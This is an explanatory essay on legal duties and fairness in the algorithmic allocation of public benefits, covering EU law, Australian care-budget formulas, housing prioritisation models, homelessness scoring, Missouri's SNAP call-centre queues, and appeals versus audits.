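Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not they concern public benefits. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it often does for public benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them.

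Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. Lena, whose city refused her a grant because software put her risk of homelessness at 42%, would fall outside it if an official had seriously considered her file. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract.

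In February 2025, the same court ruled on what people have a right to learn about such decisions (Dun & Bradstreet Austria, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the credit agency must therefore explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The agency might meet this duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but not by merely giving her a complicated formula.

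That would be a counterfactual explanation, which can alert her to a mistake but seldom proves one. The court treated trade secrets much as Winmill had treated the scoring booklet. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot give the company's secrets automatic priority.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, people who suffer a significant adverse effect can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include many used for jobs, education and public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human makes the final decision. But it does not include a right to have the decision changed. It also covers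 only AI, so software that adds up bank deposits and compares them with R624 probably would not count.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and employment. The proposal would not directly change the date of Article 86, but it would postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. Anyone relying on the article therefore needs to check from what date it applies and from what date the system in question counts as high-risk. The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it.

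The Platform Work Directive sets more specific duties for companies that assign work through an app, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Companies must tell workers the main factors their systems use, including those that determine who gets which jobs. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. Only a human may suspend or close an account, and the company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply.

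The directive also requires companies to evaluate, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives, how the system behind individual decisions affects workers. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent it, which may include changing or abandoning the system. A courier who gets few jobs may never discover that a rule disadvantages everyone in her district, but a review of the whole system could reveal it.

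### Australia's computed care budgets

Australia is moving towards a formula for disability support, while Idaho's older case remains unfinished. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for the support of people with permanent disabilities. Under plans that became public in late 2025, an assessor would interview each person using a questionnaire called I-CAN, and a computer would calculate a budget from the answers. Staff would have no discretion to change it. The appeals tribunal could order another assessment but could not set a different budget itself, much the same limit Idaho placed on its hearing officers.

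The government argues that a single assessment will treat people more consistently and spare them the expense of specialists' reports. Both are real advantages, since a family that can pay for better reports may otherwise get a larger budget for the same disability. But a second assessment with the same questionnaire would correct an assessor's mistake more easily than a fault in the formula. If the formula undervalues a rare condition, a new interview may produce the same answers and the same budget.

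The tool's reliability is therefore important, and critics dispute it. *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports claims from an anonymous tip and a researcher's submission to the Senate that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the planned tool. About 800,000 people could depend on it. The submission came from one critic and does not establish that the tool is inaccurate, but Idaho's experience suggests testing a formula before using it to set budgets.

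When Australia's Support at Home programme for older people receiving home care opened in November 2025, an algorithm used the answers to a questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to place each person in one of eight continuing funding levels. Assessors could not override a level they thought was wrong. They could record what they saw, but their professional judgment affected the level only where the questionnaire allowed for it.

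### Duties about reasons, review and rules

These laws regulate different parts of an allocation. The table separates duties to give a person reasons, duties to let a human reconsider the decision, and duties concerning the rule that applies to everyone.

| Source of the duty | Reasons | Human review | The rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| US due process, as applied in Idaho | Why the budget fell and why an appeal failed | A hearing with access to the scoring and a competent helper | A reasonably reliable formula, tested regularly |
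| Arkansas law on adopting rules | None at issue | None at issue | Public notice before adoption |
| South African High Court, under appeal | None at issue | New evidence on appeal | No unreliable checks that exclude eligible people |
| GDPR | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Human intervention when the decision rests on a contract or consent | Limits on when a decision may be fully automated |
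| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None |
| Platform Work Directive | An explanation, and written reasons for suspension | A human decision on suspension, and review on request | Regular evaluation, and changes if there is a serious risk |

Duties to give reasons are the easiest for an agency to meet without changing anyone's allocation. Duties of review help only if the reviewer can consider new facts and change the result. South Africa's appeal regulations and Idaho's hearing system prevented this in different ways. Duties about the allocation rule itself can help people who never appeal, but judges impose them cautiously because they do not want to set budgets. Winmill ordered Idaho to improve its formula but did not choose the new amounts, and Twala ordered a plan to raise the grant but did not say by how much.

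## Scarcity, staffing and the cost of appeals

Judges can order an agency to explain its formula and hear objections, but they seldom order it to build flats or hire staff. When flats are scarce, a household that wins an appeal may take another household's place. Many applicants to an understaffed agency never receive a decision they could appeal.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, by Erina Moon and Shion Guha, compares two basic kinds of prioritisation tools, which rank or group people to decide whom to serve first. Under hierarchical prioritisation, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. If supply runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of being served. Under weighted prioritisation, the agency divides the supply among the categories in fixed proportions.

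Suppose there are *B* flats, and category *i* contains *n*ᵢ households. Under strict ranking, a household's chance in the category where supply runs out is the number of flats left over from the higher categories, divided by *n*ᵢ. Under weighting, each household's chance is *w*ᵢ*B* / (*n*ᵢ*W*), up to a maximum of 1, where *w*ᵢ is the category's weight and *W* is the sum of the weights. The table shows the chances for three categories of 100 households each, with weights of 50, 30 and 20.

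| Scheme and supply | High priority | Medium priority | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 150 flats | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted, 150 flats | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Strict ranking, 60 flats | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted, 60 flats | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

When supply falls from 150 flats to 60, weighting cuts every household's chance by 60%, so a high-priority household is still two and a half times as likely to get a flat as a low-priority one. Strict ranking leaves medium-priority households with no chance, but it houses 60 high-priority households, compared with 30 under weighting. If the categories measure need well, it is hard to defend giving 30 flats to the other two categories while 70 of the neediest households go without.

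Moon and Guha tried both schemes on shelter data that Toronto collected in October 2024. They assumed the city gives families priority over single adults, and compared refugee claimants with everyone else. Claimants did better under both schemes because a larger share of them were in families. With housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking gave a place to 5.5% of claimants and 4.4% of others, a relative gap of 26%. The gap halved to 13% with weights of 70 for families and 30 for single adults, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

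An official might consider the difference of about one percentage point too small to worry about. Moon and Guha argue that a person waiting for housing is more likely to notice the relative gap. That is plausible, but they didn't ask anyone in the shelters, and few residents would know either rate. Relative gaps can also change sharply when one rate is close to zero. In another of their examples, 40% of one group and 1% of another receive something. Adding one percentage point to each rate cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20, while the difference stays at 39 points. An agency that published only one of these measures could mislead readers about the effects of a budget change.

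### How one appeal changes other people's chances

Suppose the agency has 150 flats for 100 high-priority and 100 medium-priority households, and uses strict ranking. If a medium-priority household proves that it belongs in the high-priority category, 49 flats are left for the other 99 medium-priority households. Their chances fall from 50% to about 49.5%, while the chance of the household that appealed rises from 50% to 100%. The combined loss to the other 99 equals that household's gain.

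None of the other households would notice a loss that small, and the agency would have no obvious reason to tell them. But the losses add up. After ten such appeals, the remaining 90 households have 40 flats between them, a 44% chance each, and after fifty, the remaining 50 households have no flats left.

If the appeals are justified, the other households' earlier chances depended on a mistake, and those households have no right to keep them. The case is harder when some people with good grounds do not appeal. Suppose 50 medium-priority households should really be in the high category, but only 25 have a caseworker who helps them prove it. Those 25 are now certain to get a flat. The agency has 25 flats left for the other 75 households, so the chances of the 25 who did not appeal fall from 50% to 33%. If the agency had found and corrected all 50 errors itself, all 50 households would have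 had a flat.

Under weighting, a correction instead lowers the chances of the households the agency considers neediest, those already in the high category. If one household joins them from the medium category, 101 households share the 75 high-priority flats, and the chance of getting one falls from 75% to 74.3%. The 99 households left in the medium category still have 45 flats, so their chances rise slightly.

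An agency could instead hold back some flats for successful appeals. Reserving five of the 150 would lower the medium category's initial chances under strict ranking from 50% to 45%. Everyone could see that reduction in advance, but the flats might stand empty during the appeals.

### When a more accurate score widens the gap

Correcting errors can also widen the relative gap between groups, as the formula in *The Accuracy Trap* implies. Moon and colleagues model each person as having a true level of risk, *Z*, which the agency cannot see. The agency sees a score, *Y* = *ρZ* + √(1 − *ρ*²)*ε*, where *ε* is random noise. The score ranks people perfectly when *ρ* is 1 and at random when *ρ* is 0. People in the group with the lower average risk sometimes get a place because noise raises their scores, and this happens less often when the score is more accurate.

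In their simulation, the two groups have average risks of 0.8 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the ranking is perfect and there are places for half the population, members of the two groups have chances of about 60% and 40% of being served. With places for only 5%, the chances are 7.4% and 2.6%, so members of the first group are nearly three times as likely to be served. If the score is poor (*ρ* = 0.2), the chances with places for 5% are about 5.5% and 4.5%.

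The researchers found similar gaps in real records when they selected the top 5%. In American breast cancer data, a model that predicted death within five years would have selected 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients. In Toronto child welfare data, the selection would have included 9.1% of families served by inner-city teams and 3.2% of families served by outer ones. The child welfare scores came from a language model that classified 37,201 case notes by whether each recorded progress towards the family's goals.

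Whether these gaps are unfair depends on why the groups differ. The cancer model favours Black patients because it predicts that more of them will die. If the prediction is right and the aim is to reach the patients in greatest danger, the policy should produce this gap. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they define the disadvantaged group as the one the system selects less often, which may not be the group that has suffered historically. The trap is more worrying when a score accurately measures the wrong thing, such as past medical spending instead of illness, because improving its accuracy would then exclude the wrong people more reliably.

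The real-data tests are also somewhat artificial. The researchers made scores less accurate by adding random noise, and did not compare better and worse models that agencies had used. The child welfare data included only 583 families, so the top 5% is about 29 families, and a few cases could change the ratio.

Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies calculate how the gap would change if supply fell or accuracy rose. An agency that finds a large effect could group people into broad score bands and draw lots within them, or it could expand supply. Bands would reduce the gap by ignoring real differences in risk as well as false ones. The researchers rightly treat that trade-off as a policy question.

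### Caseworkers between the score and the client

Many people handle an applicant's score before that applicant gets a home. The best-documented cases are in homelessness services. According to the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab's *Coordinated Entry and Permanent Supportive Housing*, about 770,000 Americans were homeless on a single night in 2024, 18% more than a year earlier. The American and Canadian governments require local services to coordinate their work by assessing everyone in a standard way, deciding who has priority and matching people to whatever is available.

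*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that 75.9% of the algorithms it covered predict people's vulnerability or influence to decide who should get priority. According to the review, these predictions have little practical use unless designers also consider which services exist and what each client needs.

Los Angeles used to rank people for supportive housing, which combines a rent subsidy with help from social workers, by their scores on the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. In The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023), a housing specialist said that among eligible people, "the top score is going to get the offer". *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the questionnaire did not measure vulnerability accurately. The city's homelessness authority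 now uses a revised version, and uses the score to check eligibility instead of to rank people.

Iain De Jong, who helped create the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, told Coda Story that caseworkers were meant to use it to start a conversation. He said cities skipped the conversation, and some explained that "we just don't have time". The questionnaire became a ranking tool partly because conversations require more staff than scoring does.

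Pelle Tracey, a researcher and former social worker, studied the results in Philadelphia. He spent hundreds of hours at a soup kitchen and outreach centre between 2022 and 2024, and interviewed 75 workers, volunteers and people who had been homeless. In The Philadelphia Citizen's *Housing for the Homeless Shouldn’t Be a Competition*, he says the city's system, which uses a single list, is an improvement. People once had to apply separately to many charities, which could keep places for clients they already knew.

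The city hides how the scoring works to stop people from gaming it. Some applicants conceal an addiction because they fear it will disqualify them, although it might raise their priority. Others exaggerate. A 60-year-old named Andre told Tracey that a person who tells "the absolute truth" ends up "on the back burner". Because the questions are yes-or-no, someone with several mild problems can also outscore someone with one extremely serious problem.

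Applicants also need proof of how long they have been homeless. A city database records shelter stays, but some shelters do not take part. People who sleep outside have to meet outreach workers regularly to build up a record, so someone who keeps moving may look newly homeless after years on the street. An appeal panel that relied on the same database would repeat the mistake.

Caseworkers can correct some of these errors. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Naveena Karusala and colleagues in which workers sometimes reassessed a client whose score seemed too low, to justify matching that person to a service. It also cites work by Tracey and Patricia Garcia on the burdens of this role, which found that documentation can take workers away from helping clients directly. *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless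 services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) draws on Tracey and Garcia's research to argue that frontline workers' part in these systems deserves more attention.

A reassessment works like an informal appeal. It may help someone whom the questionnaire misjudged, but it moves other people down the list, who have no way of knowing. It also helps only clients whose workers know them well and have the time. An agency could make the practice fairer by recording each reassessment and the reason for it, then checking whether other clients have the same problem.

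In Toronto, Moon, Saxena and their colleagues interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for about 60 hours. The assessment the city developed covers clients' immediate needs, the documents they have for housing applications and the support they will need once housed. Workers still relied on rules of thumb because time was short and some clients did not want to answer questions. Clients also revealed more as they came to trust staff, so a record might be incomplete when a predictive model would use it.

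A person with a correct score may still not get a timely offer, for reasons that an audit of the algorithm alone would miss. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores people for housing, but staff must then check eligibility, maintain the waiting lists and find the person whose turn has come. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) notes that these tasks affect when clients get a referral, and that some cannot accept an offer because they are in hospital or jail.

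Tracey suggests allocating some of Philadelphia's places to the most vulnerable, some to those homeless longest and some by lottery. He would also let clients and workers describe needs that the questionnaire missed, and give them more say in which programme a client enters. Dividing the places would cost little to run. The other two changes need somebody to read what people write and talk to them about it, which is difficult given the shortage of time that De Jong described.

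### Missouri's telephone queue

A staff shortage can exclude people even when the number who may receive help is unlimited. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives Americans on low incomes money for food, and an award to one household does not leave less for another. But applicants must complete an interview. Missouri had federal permission not to schedule these interviews, and instead wrote to applicants telling them to call within five days. Applicants had 30 days to complete the interview.

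*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines Holmes v. Knodell, a lawsuit brought after many Missouri applicants could not get through by phone for an interview. About half of the state's application denials were procedural, meaning that the state refused people for a reason such as a missed interview without finding them ineligible. One passage of the paper instead gives the figure as half of all applicants in one month of 2023, which would be much worse. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and one plaintiff dialled ten times in three days.

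The court held that the state had violated due process by refusing people "not based on the merits of their application" but because they missed interviews that the state had made too hard to get. Daw and colleagues know of no earlier court that reached this conclusion about a call centre. The barrier was an automated telephone system with too few staff, not an algorithm that scored or rejected applicants, and that makes it harder to remove than a faulty rule. In an earlier case, Barry v. Lyon, a state had used automated matching to add an unlawful condition for food assistance, and it could comply by switching the matching off.

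Redialling makes such a queue worse. Suppose 100 new applicants call each day and staff can complete 80 interviews. In the long run, 20 people a day must give up. If 40% of callers who hang up never try again, then 50 people hang up each day, of whom 20 give up and 30 call back. The line receives 130 calls a day, and callers abandon 38% of them. Now suppose people need the food more urgently, and only 10% of those who hang up never try again. The line receives 280 calls a day and callers abandon 71% of them, but staff still complete only 80 interviews. The share of abandoned calls therefore does not show what share of applicants missed out, because one person may abandon many calls.

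Call-centre managers often plan staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that a caller who hangs up never returns, so each abandoned call shortens the queue for good. Daw and colleagues built a model in which some callers try again within hours and others after several days. Some people who reach an agent must call back later with documents, and those who get benefits return for another interview every six months. The table shows how many staff four Missouri call centres would need under each approach to bring the average wait below a minute.

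| Call centre | Actual staff | Needed if callers return | Needed according to Erlang-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 52 | 13 |
| 2 | 52 | 194 | 125 |
| 3 | 72 | 217 | 203 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 | 58 |

At the second centre, where callers who got through typically waited almost two hours, a manager who followed Erlang-A would hire 69 too few people. At the fourth, the two approaches agree. The recommendation of 13 staff for the first centre is clearly wrong, since callers there already waited more than four minutes with 32.5 staff. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that Erlang-A fitted that centre's waiting times badly. They had no direct data on how many callers redial, so they tried a range of assumptions. The model is more reliable for comparing possible changes than for predicting exact waits.

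Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. According to the model, the state could reach that target with no new staff if it cut the time per call by 75%, or if it renewed benefits once a year instead of every six months. With 50 more staff, halving the time per call would be enough. Calls at the second centre took about 22 minutes, so a 75% cut would reduce them to five and a half minutes. Agents use these interviews to ask about income and explain complicated rules. If they rushed, they might make more mistakes, which would lead to more calls and appeals. Renewing benefits less often seems safer, although it may require a change in federal policy.

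Letting people choose when to call can help them. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which flexible, on-demand interviews increased approvals by 6%. Missouri offered applicants much the same freedom but had too few staff to answer their calls.

### Appeals and continuous quality control

Someone who cannot get through to an interview line will probably struggle to arrange an appeal as well. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability benefits, argued that appeals are a poor way to make a mass programme fair. As Daw and colleagues summarise his view, appeals are burdensome and reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. Because accuracy and promptness depend on the whole system, he thought the agency should monitor its decisions continuously and correct problems before anyone complains, which he called the management side of due process.

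Figures from American health insurance support the first part of his argument. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, mostly for people over 65, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that these insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed fewer than one in ten denials.

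People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we cannot assume that 81.7% of the other denials were also mistakes. But even if only a quarter were, that would be about 700,000 errors, more than twice as many as appeals corrected. The figures do not show how many denials involved an algorithm, so they are evidence about appeals in general and not about automated decisions. Also, approving one patient's treatment does not directly take it from another. Appeals succeed much less often where places are limited, as in English infant classes, where the success rate is 9.7%.

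Comparable counts for housing are harder to find. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports on interviews about how applicants deal with refusals of housing assistance. The 44 interviewees, from the northeastern United States and southern India, included applicants, officials, lawyers, social workers and charity staff. The researchers chose to study decisions made without algorithms, and did not measure how often people who contest a decision win.

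A random audit can find errors that appeals miss. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 80 errors. If staff instead recheck 400 refusals at random, they will find about 40 errors. That is fewer, but the agency can estimate from the audit that roughly 7% to 13% of its refusals are wrong, which it could not learn from appeals. If most of the 40 errors come from one badly worded question, the agency can correct the question and reopen every case it affected.

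Audits also take less staff time than hearings in some circumstances. A two-hour hearing takes as much of one official's time as five calls at the second Missouri centre. If a court required more hearings and an agency moved staff from its telephone line to hold them, it could refuse more people who had never had a chance to apply properly.

The case for keeping individual hearings is still strong. An auditor who rechecks a file can see only what is in it. Lena's eviction notice was missing from the city's form, so a perfect audit of her file would have confirmed the refusal. An audit also doesn't help a wrongly refused person outside the sample unless her case shares a fault with one inside it. And if Lind and Tyler were right that people value a hearing as a sign of their standing, a low error rate will not replace it.

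Agencies also choose what their audits measure. The federal government checks random samples of SNAP case files, but mainly for wrong eligibility decisions and for payments that were too high or too low. These checks reveal little about how many eligible people gave up trying to get through by phone. Missouri's problem reached court because individual applicants sued. To catch such a failure without a lawsuit, an agency would have to sample from everyone who tried to apply, including those who never reached an interviewer, and call them back to ask what happened.
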